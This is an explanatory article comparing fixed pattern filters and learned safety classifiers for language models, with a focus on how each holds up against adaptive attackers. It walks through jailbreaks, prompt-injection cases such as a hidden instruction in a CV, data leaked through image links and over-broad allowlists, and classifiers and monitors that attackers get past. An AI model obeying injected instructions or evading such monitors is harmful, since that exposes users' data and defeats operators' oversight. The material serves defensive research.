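# Fixed pattern filters and learned safety classifiers under adaptive attack

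## The two kinds of filter and how an attacker adapts to them

A language model is a program that generates text in reply to a request. Companies that offer one to the public usually run separate filters around it to stop harmful requests and answers. These filters come in two kinds. A pattern filter blocks text or files that match a fixed list. The list may contain literal strings, regular expressions (short formulas that describe a family of strings, such as "any sixteen digits in a row") or hashes (fingerprints computed from known forbidden files). A learned classifier is a model trained to score content for harm, and the service blocks whatever scores above a chosen threshold. A filter's coverage is the set of inputs or outputs it blocks.

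Both kinds of filter make mistakes, and people who want forbidden content look for those mistakes. Security engineers and AI developers disagree about which kind fails less badly once an attacker has studied it. They also disagree about whether a layered defence, which applies several filters to the same request or answer, leaves fewer gaps than a single filter.

### Where the filters sit

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) survey filters for language models in *SoK* and sort them by position. Input filters check the request before it reaches the model, output filters check the answer before it reaches the user, and a third group checks the model's internal numbers while it is computing. When any of them blocks, the service returns a stock refusal. Input filters save the computation of generating an answer that nobody will receive. Output filters add delay because they have to wait for the answer,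 but they can catch harmful text even when the request looked innocent.

The filter is rarely the only obstacle, because developers also train the model itself to refuse. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the filter lets it through and the model then produces the harmful content. They therefore count separately how many attacks pass the filter and how many of them end in harm. A heavily disguised request may pass the filter but be unintelligible to the model. It is then not a bypass, because a bypass must also achieve the attacker's aim.

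### One request through each kind

Suppose a confectioner runs a chat assistant and doesn't want it to discuss an unannounced sweet code-named Project Marzipan. Its pattern filter has a single entry, "project marzipan". A customer types "What is PROJECT   Marzipan?" The filter first applies normalisation, which rewrites text into a standard form. Here it changes capitals to lower case, removes punctuation and reduces repeated spaces to one. It then finds the entry in the result and blocks the message. The filter always treats the same message the same way, and an engineer can identify the entry that caused the block.

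Another customer asks about the new almond sweet coming out in spring. This is the same secret, but the message contains no listed string, so it passes. A parent then asks for ideas for a "school project: marzipan animals". The normalisation step that caught the first customer's odd spacing removes the colon, which produces the listed string, so the filter blocks a harmless question.

Suppose the confectioner instead uses a learned classifier, trained on examples of prying questions and ordinary ones. It gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and the service blocks messages that score above a threshold of 0.5. Say the first customer's message scores 0.97, the question about spring 0.74 and the marzipan animals 0.06. The service blocks the first two and answers the parent, as the confectioner wanted. But a fourth customer, who asks only which almond sweets are on sale, scores 0.55 and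 gets a refusal, and no engineer can point to an entry that explains why. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would let this customer's question through, but it would also let through the question about spring.

### Detectors, judges and probes

Learned classifiers take three main forms. One is the small detector, a compact model used only to classify text. An example is Prompt Guard, which is included in the survey by Wang and colleagues. Its developers took a general-purpose text classifier and trained it further to separate safe inputs from unsafe ones.

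A service can also use a language model as a judge, giving it a written instruction and the text to assess, then reading the verdict from its reply. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe this set-up at Google DeepMind and note that its main drawback is expense, because a judge about as capable as the model it watches can double the cost of the service. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, cut that cost at Anthropic by having the model that held the conversation judge it too. After each response, the model receives a short instruction and returns a compact assessment that includes the type of harm and a priority for human review.

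The probe is the least familiar form. As a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers instead of on the text. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues test, the probe multiplies the activations $x_j$ of each token by a fixed set of learned weights $w$ and averages over all $n$ tokens:

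$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} x_j$$

The probe adds a constant $b$ to $s$ and applies a squashing function $\sigma$ to get a score between 0 and 1. The service steps in when this score, $\sigma(s+b)$, exceeds the threshold $\tau$. The language model already computes the activations the probe uses, so the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues put the saving over a language-model judge at more than 10,000-fold. Averaging suits short messages better than long documents, so they also built probes that use the highest-scoring token or stretch of text.

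Developers often combine the forms. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe has two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one are blocked, and the rest go to a language-model judge. Fewer than one request in ten reached the judge, and the combination missed fewer harmful requests than the judge alone. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports the same pattern, even with a judge weaker than the probe.

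### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Filters face two sorts of attack, and people mix up the names. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, complained that he kept seeing "prompt injection" where the writer meant "jailbreaking". The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user, meant to get round the restrictions on what the model will produce. Prompt injection, in the sense that matters most for filters, means instructions hidden in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and meant to redirect it. The attacker is then a third party, and the user is often the victim. (NIST calls this the indirect kind, and also recognises a direct kind in which the user types the overriding instructions.)

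In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, illustrates prompt injection with a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application. This can work because a language model doesn't separate instructions from data. It predicts the next token from all the text it is given, whether the recruiter or the candidate wrote it.

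The two attacks pose different problems for a filter. A jailbreak tries to elicit content that is harmful in itself, so a classifier trained on harmful content has something to detect. The hidden line in the CV has harmless wording that a hiring manager might also use, and it is an attack only because it appears in the CV. A jailbreaker also sees a refusal within seconds and can try again, whereas the job candidate may find out only weeks later, from whether they are invited to interview.

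### Attackers who adjust

The easiest way to evaluate a filter is a static test, which runs it against a fixed collection of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) object that these collections consist of prompts that worked on some earlier model at the time of publication. A defender could copy every prompt into a pattern filter and get a perfect score, but that score would not show whether the filter could stop a new attack. Training a classifier on the collection raises the same concern to a lesser degree.

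An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted against the particular filter it faces. Nasr and colleagues describe it as a loop in which the attacker proposes candidates, scores them, and uses the best to propose the next batch. A person, a search program or another language model can run the loop. The choice of test greatly affects how well a defence appears to work. Nasr and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on twelve defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

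*Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) measures how much adaptation helps an attacker. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to test it.) A language model attacks a probe with a threshold of 0.5. The experimenters record the probe's failure rate on the first batch of attempts, before the attacker has had any feedback, and again over the second half of the run, when it has had a chance to refine its approach. The first rate is close to what a static test would give, and the difference between the two rates is how much the attacker gained by learning. In a separate test, the attacker looks for harmless messages that the probe wrongly flags.

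How fast an attacker can learn depends on access. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels, which carry over from models to filters:

- With the decision only, the attacker finds out whether an attempt passed. Each attempt yields a single yes or no, and on a public service even that can be murky, because a refusal may come from the filter or from the model behind it.
- With the scores, the attacker can tell that one blocked attempt came closer to passing than another, and so can improve step by step.
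- With the full model, the attacker can calculate which changes would lower the score, on a private machine where the defender has no logs.

The middle level of access hardly exists for a pattern filter, since a string either matches or doesn't. Full access means having the list of patterns, which lets an attacker check any text against it at leisure.

NIST uses the older terms black-box, grey-box and white-box for minimal, partial and full knowledge. Grey-box knowledge varies widely. An attacker might know a classifier's design but not its parameters, or have data similar to its training data. Attacks found on a model that anyone can download sometimes also work on closed ones, so secrecy protects a filter less if it resembles a public one. Operators can limit what attackers learn by withholding scores and capping the number of queries. NIST lists both measures but warns that they can interfere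 with legitimate uses.

### Overblocking and the two error rates

In April 1996 a resident of Scunthorpe, England, tried to open an account with the internet provider AOL, but the registration program rejected the town's name because its second to fifth letters spell an obscenity. According to RISKS Digest (1996), a mailing list about computer failures, the customer talked to AOL's staff and discovered that the program accepted "Sconthorpe". Smith (2016), in *What Made Scunthorpe Famous*, adds that a spokeswoman told the local paper that AOL had renamed the town to avoid causing offence, while its technicians worked on removing the block. Engineers have since used the name "Scunthorpe problem" for cases where a filter blocks innocent text because a forbidden string appears inside it. Smith records that the Horniman Museum in London lost email to its own spam filter in 2004, and that the problem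 was still occurring in 2016, when Facebook would not let a band advertise a concert in Scunthorpe.

A filter can block too much and too little at once. In 2020, Twitter's anti-pornography filter kept the name of Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, off the list of trending topics, while several misspellings of his name trended. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* describes the case, citing a Guardian report. Learned classifiers don't avoid the problem entirely. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, certain words caused the probes to wrongly flag low-stakes text as high-stakes.

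Two rates put numbers on these errors. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that the filter blocks. The second looks tiny in most publications, and on a large service it isn't. Take 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

$$999{,}900 \times 0.001 \approx 1{,}000$$

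The filter blocks about 1,000 legitimate requests. Even if it also catches all 100 harmful ones, ten out of every eleven requests it blocks are legitimate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, 99 out of every 100 are. This share grows as harmful requests become rarer, and catching more attacks cannot fix the problem.

An attack success rate means little without a false-positive rate, because a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. The developer of any learned classifier can reduce attack success by lowering the threshold, but the filter then blocks more legitimate requests. Kramár and colleagues choose their thresholds to minimise a weighted mix of both errors, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over unrelated traffic. They work on cyberattacks, where a criminal's request can look very much like a defender's. Zhang and colleagues report both detection and false-positive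 rates. Self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. That false-positive rate would be hard to accept in a filter that refuses customers' requests, but here a flag only marks a conversation for attention. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it does not account for harmful conversations that both missed.

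Two filters can therefore be compared fairly only on the same legitimate traffic and at similar false-positive rates. The operator of a pattern filter can add, remove or rewrite entries but has no threshold to adjust, so the practical approach is to measure that filter's false-positive rate first and then set the classifier's threshold to match it. Measuring a low rate accurately takes a lot of data. Wang and colleagues use 1,805 ordinary prompts, which is a good number for a research benchmark, but a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly block only about two of them, too few to distinguish it reliably from a filter with a rate of 0.2%.

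### What failing gracefully means

Even when filters have equal false-positive rates, their attack success rates don't measure much of what an operator cares about once an attacker has found a bypass. We can split the question of whether a filter fails gracefully into four smaller questions.

1. How much effort does the first bypass take? The answer may come in attempts, hours, money or skill, and it depends on the attacker's access. Nasr and colleagues deliberately leave this aside. They follow the custom in security research of giving the attacker ample computing power and asking only whether a defence holds, so a defence that falls in an afternoon and one that falls after a month of expert work can end up with the same mark.

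2. How much does that bypass open up? It may work for one request or for many. A universal jailbreak is a single attack that works for many or all forbidden requests. A bypass can also spread from person to person, as Smith illustrates with a remark by the video presenter Tom Scott about school word filters: once one pupil knows the way round, so do all the pupil's friends.

3. Does the defender notice? David C points out that attackers will probably have to hone their attack, so failed attempts can give them away before they succeed. That holds only while they practise on the live system. An attacker with a copy of the filter can make all the mistakes in private.

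4. How fast and how widely does a repair work? An operator can add an entry to a list in minutes, but the new entry may stop only one wording of the attack. Retraining a classifier takes longer and may also stop attacks that resemble the first one. Either repair can block new legitimate requests, so the false-positive rate needs measuring again afterwards.

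## The view that fixed filters give a guarantee learned ones cannot

Supporters of fixed filters make their boldest claim about the effort needed for a first bypass. They argue that, for certain attacks, no amount of skill, time or computing will get a listed string past the filter. Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, and the developer Simon Willison both argue along these lines, though neither claims it for word lists in general. The claim is correct for strings, but people disagree about how many of an operator's concerns can be addressed by blocking strings.

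### The guarantee and a 20-character key

Let $L$ be the list and $N(x)$ the text $x$ after normalisation. A pattern filter that blocks whatever is on its list guarantees, for every text $x$:

$$\text{if some } \ell \in L \text{ occurs in } N(x), \text{ then the filter blocks } x$$

This guarantee does not depend on probability or on any assumption about the attacker. It holds equally whether the attacker has the list, the source code and a data centre or only a phone. But it covers only the strings in a text, not what the text means.

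Suppose a company's assistant has access to a 20-character key for the payment system, and the company sets up an output filter that blocks only that key. No answer that goes through the filter will contain those 20 characters in a row, even if an attacker completely controls the model. The filter will also almost never block an innocent answer. If the key consists of random letters and digits, there are $62^{20} \approx 7 \times 10^{35}$ possible keys, so an answer won't contain this one by accident. The company therefore avoids the usual trade-off between attack success and false positives.

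The guarantee does not extend to an answer that contains only the first 19 characters, although the attacker then needs at most 62 guesses to find the last. It doesn't extend to the key in another encoding, or in pieces spread over several answers. Nor does it apply to channels that bypass the filter: if the assistant can also send email and the filter only checks chat answers, the key can leave by email. (A contest at the 2024 SaTML conference on machine-learning security set attackers against models guarding a secret in roughly this way.)

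The company can widen the guarantee by normalising more. If the normalisation step removes spaces, for example, the filter also blocks the key with spaces in it. Critics object that this work never ends, because each rule deals with one family of disguises and attackers can look for another. Normalisation also has to handle non-printing Unicode characters, which Microsoft mentions as one way to hide text from a human reader. Language models make this harder because they can work with text in many encodings. One of Microsoft's own defences relies on this ability. It encodes untrusted documents so that the model can tell them apart from the user's instructions.

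The objection is right, but the guarantee still holds because it applies only to $N(x)$. The filter can, however, cover much less than its list appears to. More normalisation also causes more accidental matches, which hardly matters for a random key but is a serious problem for ordinary words, as the parent with the marzipan animals found.

The guarantee also assumes that the filter finishes its search. Some regular-expression engines try possible matches one after another, and with a badly written expression the number of possibilities can double with each extra character. Thirty characters can then require about a billion attempts, so a short message can stall the filter. The guarantee fails if the service lets messages through when the filter times out, but if the service holds them back, an attacker can overload it. Operators can avoid this by using an engine whose running time grows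 only in proportion to the length of the text, though such engines lack a few features. Lists of literal strings and hashes don't have this problem.

### When the pattern is the harm

The key filter works well because the string on the list is itself what the company wants to keep from leaking. The same is true of a hash of a known illegal file, or the address of a server that must not receive data. "Project marzipan", by contrast, only stood in for a topic.

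A fixed filter is less useful if attackers can get what they want from text that doesn't contain the string. They can sometimes get the key this way, because a person who receives it in another encoding can decode it. Disguising a forbidden address mostly fails, because a browser will only contact the attacker's server if it can interpret the address it receives. A filter that interprets addresses exactly as the browser does therefore leaves very little room for disguise.

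Microsoft's best example is of this kind. In a common form of prompt injection, hidden instructions make an assistant collect the user's private data, write it into the web address of an image, and include that image in its answer. The browser loads the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker. After Johann Rehberger, an outside security researcher, reported such a flaw, Microsoft blocked this route with a fixed rule, and then did the same for certain untrusted links. The rule works whether or not anyone notices the injection.

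Microsoft calls a defence like this deterministic because it can guarantee that a particular attack will fail, even though the system contains a language model. Microsoft classes its own learned classifier, Prompt Shields, as probabilistic, meaning that it only makes attacks less likely to succeed. The company trained it on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, for their "hard guarantees", but concedes that nobody yet knows how to detect injections deterministically. It therefore uses the classifier to look for attacks and fixed rules to limit what a successful attack can do. In its guidance for developers, *defend indirect prompt injection*, Microsoft also tells them to expect some attacks to succeed and to combine both sorts of defence.

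Many of Microsoft's deterministic measures aren't filters, such as access permissions on documents and a rule that the user must approve an email before Outlook sends it. Microsoft's argument is better support for fixed rules in general than for pattern filters in particular. Blocking images and links also closes only those routes for leaking data. An assistant that can use other tools may still leak data through them. In the extreme case, each choice to use a tool or not could reveal one bit.

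### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five more names with the same effect and traces it to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. The filter probably began with Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. After ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery, Hood threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements.

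The filter consistently stopped ChatGPT at the listed names, in any context. But the harm was a false statement about a person, and the name was only a proxy for it. So the filter also blocked true statements about Hood and hindered everyone who shared a listed name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. The filter would presumably also have missed a libel that identified Hood by his office. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and removed the block. None of the names affected developers who used the model through OpenAI's programming interface, so any protection the filter gave was limited to the consumer app.

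The filter also let strangers interrupt a chat. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in faint lettering on a picture of a maths problem, and the chat stopped when ChatGPT processed the picture. A website owner could have stopped ChatGPT from handling a page by adding a listed name to it. A learned classifier has a similar weakness, since anyone can put alarming text on a web page. But Goodside could be sure in advance that the name would work, because the filter had the reliability that supporters value.

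Much of the damage, though, came from OpenAI's choice to end the conversation when the filter found the name. A filter that deleted the name and let the answer continue would have given the same guarantee.

### Blocklists and allowlists

All the filters discussed so far use a blocklist, which lets through whatever it doesn't recognise. An allowlist instead guarantees that nothing outside the list gets through. Disguising a forbidden address no longer helps the attacker, because the disguised version isn't on the list either. However, the filter also blocks every legitimate item that nobody thought to add. Operators can tolerate this for web addresses or file types, but not for conversation, because nobody can list all the harmless sentences.

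The record of allowlists in AI products is mixed. Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, collects several failures from 2026:

- Anthropic's Claude has a tool for fetching web pages, which was meant to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. Willison had been impressed by this design. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched, and a researcher used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed that permission altogether.
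- Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could send data only to listed domains. Anthropic's own service was among them, and the security firm PromptArmor showed that an attacker could have the agent upload the user's files there, to the attacker's account.
- The email assistant Superhuman allowed images from Google's documents domain. That domain also hosts forms, which anyone can create and which store whatever arrives.

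No forbidden address got past the filter in any of these cases. Each rule worked as written but permitted more than its developers had realised. An allowlisted domain is also a proxy for, roughly, "a place where attackers can't collect data", and a large shared service doesn't fit that description. Narrower entries bring the guarantee closer to what the operator wants.

Lists of permitted commands do worse. Snowflake's coding agent treated a simple file-reading command as safe to run without approval, and PromptArmor found that other commands could be nested inside it. Willison doesn't trust such lists at all. Commands form a small programming language, and checking how a command starts isn't enough to determine what all of it will do. Willison would rather assume that an agent might run anything, and have the operating system restrict which files and network connections it can reach.

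Willison's favorite fixed measure is OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available for ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. It limits the network requests that could carry data out, and no AI system decides which requests to allow. Hidden instructions can still distort ChatGPT's answers, but they have far fewer ways to send data to an attacker. OpenAI's head of security said that the mode wasn't meant for everyone, because users lose some functions.

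### Why catching most attacks is not enough

Willison's case against learned filters starts from a comparison with SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into a web form. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable answer to prompt injection. That same month he argued that a defence that works 99% of the time is no good in security, because attackers will find the remaining 1%; ArnoldIT's *Let Technology Solve the Problem* (2022) quotes the passage. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he is equally critical of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks.

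Simple arithmetic shows the force of this. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts passes is

$$1 - 0.99^{n}$$

which is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who sends the same blocked message 300 times may get nowhere, while someone who learns from each refusal may need far fewer. Willison, in *Prompt injection*, puts the weight on motivation: if a way through exists, a determined attacker will work it out, however obscure it is.

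Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a language-model judge reviews each action before it runs. In 2026, Anthropic commissioned a test of 720 prompt injection attempts against three models in this mode, and none succeeded. Later the same month, Rehberger found an attack that worked 80% of the time. It used misleading files in the agent's environment but contained no hidden instructions, so it wasn't strictly a prompt injection and the test hadn't covered it.

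In the other episode, a developer invited the public to email his AI assistant and trick it into revealing a secret. All of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. Willison was impressed but saw no guarantee in the result. With no successes in 6,000 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.05% (at 95% confidence), and that limit applies only to attackers like those who took part. An output filter with the secret as its one entry would have ruled out a verbatim leak.

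The argument has limits. In an interview with the analyst firm RedMonk, Willison explained that he is concerned with security holes in applications built on language models. A single successful attack on such an application may empty a mailbox. If the worst outcome is one offensive answer, a filter that stops 99% of such answers is well worth having. The argument also counts against any pattern filter that matches strings as a proxy for meaning, because that filter has gaps too, and they are often wider. It therefore favours fixed rules only where their guarantee covers the whole harm.

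Willison also distrusts AI-based protections because they are "non-deterministic by nature", but many learned classifiers always give the same text the same score. A better objection is that nobody can describe which texts a classifier blocks without running it on each one. With a pattern filter, an engineer can read the list of patterns and test it on last month's traffic. The filter is also immune to prompt injection because it can't follow instructions, whereas a language-model judge is vulnerable to it, like any other language model.

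But an audit requires access to the list. ChatGPT's users had to find the blocked names by trial and error, and even then journalists disagreed about why the names were blocked. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* accused the Ars Technica reporter of presenting speculation as knowledge, and the reporter stood by the story.

### Certificates for learned classifiers

Researchers have tried to give learned classifiers guarantees of their own, which they call certificates. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed the first certificate for harmful prompts in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, using a method called erase-and-check. They designed it to counter attacks that add a string of odd-looking tokens to a forbidden request so that a model no longer refuses it.

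The method puts a simple procedure around an existing classifier. It first has the classifier score the whole request, then the request without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a maximum of $d$ tokens. If the classifier flags any of these versions, the procedure blocks the request. Suppose the classifier flags "What is Project Marzipan?" and an attacker adds five tokens of gibberish. The version with five tokens erased is the original question, so the classifier flags it. For a request $P$ and an added string $\alpha$:

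$$\text{if the classifier flags } P \text{ and } |\alpha| \le d, \text{ the procedure blocks } P + \alpha$$

This holds for every possible $\alpha$ up to that length. To certify the procedure on a set of harmful requests, one only has to measure how many of them the classifier flags when there is no attack. Kumar and colleagues got 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the classifier and 100% with a small trained detector. Without the procedure, 12 well-chosen tokens cut the small detector's detection rate to zero.

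The certificate covers only added tokens. A reworded request is a different $P$, and the classifier may not flag it. The 100% figure was measured on 120 short, blunt requests from the same collection as the training examples. The false-positive rate was about 2% for the small detector and up to 3% for Llama 2, because each extra version is another chance for a false alarm.

How long the check takes depends on where the attacker may add tokens. If they all come at the end, only $d$ extra versions need checking. If they form one block anywhere in the request, the small detector took 0.3 seconds to check for blocks of up to 30 tokens. If they can be scattered, the procedure has to try every combination, which took 0.32 seconds for up to two tokens, 4.6 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six. Those times are for requests averaging 14 tokens. A 1,000-token email has about $1.4 \times 10^{15}$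 ways to erase six tokens.

A pattern filter provides part of this guarantee without extra computation. A search for the 20-character key finds it in a single pass, no matter how much text an attacker puts before or after it. Erase-and-check gives a learned classifier the same property only for added text up to a fixed length, and it takes more computation, but it also covers harmful requests that nobody had to list.

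Later certificates make different compromises. SmoothLLM alters random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the results, and its certificate assumes that an attack fails completely once enough characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually, and replaces the assumption with a probability estimated from known attacks. That is more realistic, but the success rate of a new kind of attack may not fall at the same speed. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) certifies a classifier against changes up to a fixed size, provided its initial verdict is clear enough. *CluCERT*, by Wang, Jin and colleagues, addresses synonym substitution, which is closer to rewording.

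Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, looked for a guarantee about meaning. They trained three classifiers on harmful text and ran 10,000 toxic messages through each, recording the activations just before the final score. They drew a box around these points and checked whether every point inside it would score above the threshold. The final score rises with a weighted sum of the activations, so the lowest score in the box is at a corner, and a single calculation finds it. All three classifiers failed, and so did every version with several smaller boxes.

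The failure is less significant than it sounds, because some of the 10,000 messages scored as low as 0.002, and any box drawn around a missed message contains at least that miss. Kezins and colleagues therefore also fitted a statistical model to the points and calculated how much of the modelled harm would score above the threshold. They used one threshold that balanced false positives and false negatives, and a stricter one low enough to catch all 100 harmful test messages. The false-positive rates in the table follow from the precision and recall they report on 200 test messages.

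| Classifier | Certified share, balanced threshold | False-positive rate | Certified share, strict threshold | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 6% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 25% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 3% | 80% | 3% |

BERT's perfect certificate thus comes from a filter that blocks more than half of all harmless messages. The largest model has the most usable result, but a fifth of the modelled harm still falls outside its certificate. These percentages describe toxic messages as people ordinarily write them, but an attacker would pick messages from the uncertified part. Because the method checks only the last step of the classifier, the operator can't use it to identify those messages.

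## The view that learned classifiers protect better because they generalise

Supporters of learned classifiers argue that attackers have less freedom than the variety of possible wordings suggests. However a forbidden request is worded, it must still convey to the model what the attacker wants, and the answer must still be useful. A classifier that detects meaning can therefore block wordings that nobody listed, though supporters rarely claim that this protection is guaranteed.

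### Why meaning is harder to change than wording

A customer could ask the confectioner's assistant about Project Marzipan in French, in verse or as a riddle. The pattern filter would need an entry for each version. A learned classifier may catch all of them, even if its training examples were all plain English questions, because developers usually build it from a language model that has learned how French relates to English. Researchers call it generalisation when a classifier gives the right verdict on inputs that differ from its training examples.

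Wang and colleagues similarly argue that, because every jailbreak is meant to produce a harmful answer, a filter can look for the intention behind the request or for harm in the answer itself. They conclude that learned filters work better against new attacks than rule-based ones do.

Disguising a request also makes the model's answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this effect for two attacks that disguise both the request and the answer. Without disguise, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. With the disguises it scored 49% and 32%, and guessing would give 25%. So an attacker who hides the meaning from the filter partly hides it from the model too. But one disguise lowered the score much more than the other, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises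 that impair the model less.

The argument also requires that the filter can decode whatever the model can decode, and small classifiers often can't. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a small detector that caught 95.9% of harmful prompts in a static test and took about 38 milliseconds per prompt. It has trouble telling encoded prompts from harmless text, so its developers put regular expressions in front to find the encoded parts and decode them. The learned classifier therefore relies on fixed patterns to recover the meaning it is supposed to detect. Another family of attacks scored so low that catching it required cutting the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03, which risks more false positives.

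### From written rules to training examples

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-known attempt to put this argument into practice. The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules for what to block and what to allow. The published constitution covers chemical weapons. Its harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while its harmless ones include school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of baking. The harmless categories also include crimes such as making a fake ID, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons.

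Anthropic then turns the rules into training data in several steps:

1. A language model writes requests on every topic in the constitution, and then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. Anthropic uses a version of its model without training to refuse. A second model removes any refusals that turn up anyway, because they would teach the classifier the wrong thing.
2. Other programs multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and combining such changes. Each new version keeps the label of the original because its meaning hasn't changed. This step, called augmentation, pushes the classifier to ignore wording.
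3. For the first prototype, a language model also invented new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Anthropic later dropped this step for the chemical-weapons classifier, because the supposedly harmless examples it produced were too close to the forbidden topics.
4. Researchers add a large pool of ordinary harmless text, which they collected from contractors and not from users.

Including a list of permitted topics improved detection of attacks by more than 40%. If the classifier confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry, the developers have to set a high threshold to avoid blocking ordinary requests, which lets more attacks through.

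### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Anthropic trains two classifiers on this data. The input classifier is a language model that receives the whole request inside a template describing the task. The template ends just before the verdict, and the score comes from the probability the model assigns to "harmful" as the next word.

The output classifier has a harder job, because users expect to see an answer appear word by word. It produces a new score after every token, and the service stops the answer as soon as a score exceeds the threshold. But the label in the training data describes the complete answer, while the classifier has to predict it from the part written so far. Sharma and colleagues therefore train it on a running maximum. If $z_k$ is the raw score at token $k$, the prediction after $t$ tokens is

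$$p_t = \max_{k \le t} \sigma(z_k)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same squashing function as in the probe. This prediction can rise but never fall, which matches how the service works: once it has stopped an answer, it can't take that back. Training on the maximum alone is unstable, because each answer then corrects only its highest-scoring token. So training starts with the separate score at each token and shifts gradually to the maximum.

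A classifier could recognise every harmful answer and still stop some too late. Sharma and colleagues checked for this on 10,000 answers to attacks, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They cut each answer blocked by the output classifier at the token where the classifier's score crossed the threshold, and found that 117 of these fragments already contained harmful information. At most about 4.5% of the attacks therefore yielded anything useful, counting both the answers that passed and those stopped too late.

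Because the two thresholds have to work together, the researchers tried many pairs and chose the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. For example, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on real multi-turn conversations and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful.

The output classifier checks the answer without the request, so it can't decode an answer written in a private code. Anthropic therefore has the input classifier also block any attempt to agree on a code with the model, whatever the subject. As a result, a parent who wants a secret alphabet for a child's treasure hunt could be refused.

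### What the first version cost

The prototype that Anthropic gave to outside red-teamers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product. The improved version for chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations that Sharma and colleagues tested. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The average conversation had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so most of the added cost came from checking inputs.

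The 0.38-point figure applies to a narrow constitution. When the researchers applied the same improved methods to the prototype's constitution, which also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

The classifiers also block some kinds of harmless question more often than others. They wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which are closer to what a working chemist might ask. They blocked 3.4% of chemistry questions from real users, in addition to the 3.6% that the model had refused by itself. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of detection, so Sharma and colleagues think the problem will shrink as models improve.

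### Attacks left out of training

If learned classifiers generalise, they should catch attacks unlike any they were trained on. To test this, Sharma and colleagues built 5,681 jailbreak attempts using techniques they had kept out of the augmentation step. Some were entirely new, and some were designed to get past classifiers. Claude alone blocked 14% of the attempts, and with the classifiers it blocked more than 95%.

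The specialised training seems to matter too, not just the underlying language model. Sharma and colleagues also tried a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a judge with written instructions and no specialised training. It missed more attacks than the trained classifiers, refused more ordinary requests and cost more, even when its instructions included 32 worked examples.

The 95% figure probably overstates the classifiers' performance a little. The output classifier did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones, the reverse of what one would expect. Sharma and colleagues suggest that many of the unfamiliar techniques damaged the model's answers and made them look more suspicious. If so, the result is partly due to weak attacks. All the attempts also aimed at the same ten questions, and none of the attackers could learn from a refusal and try again.

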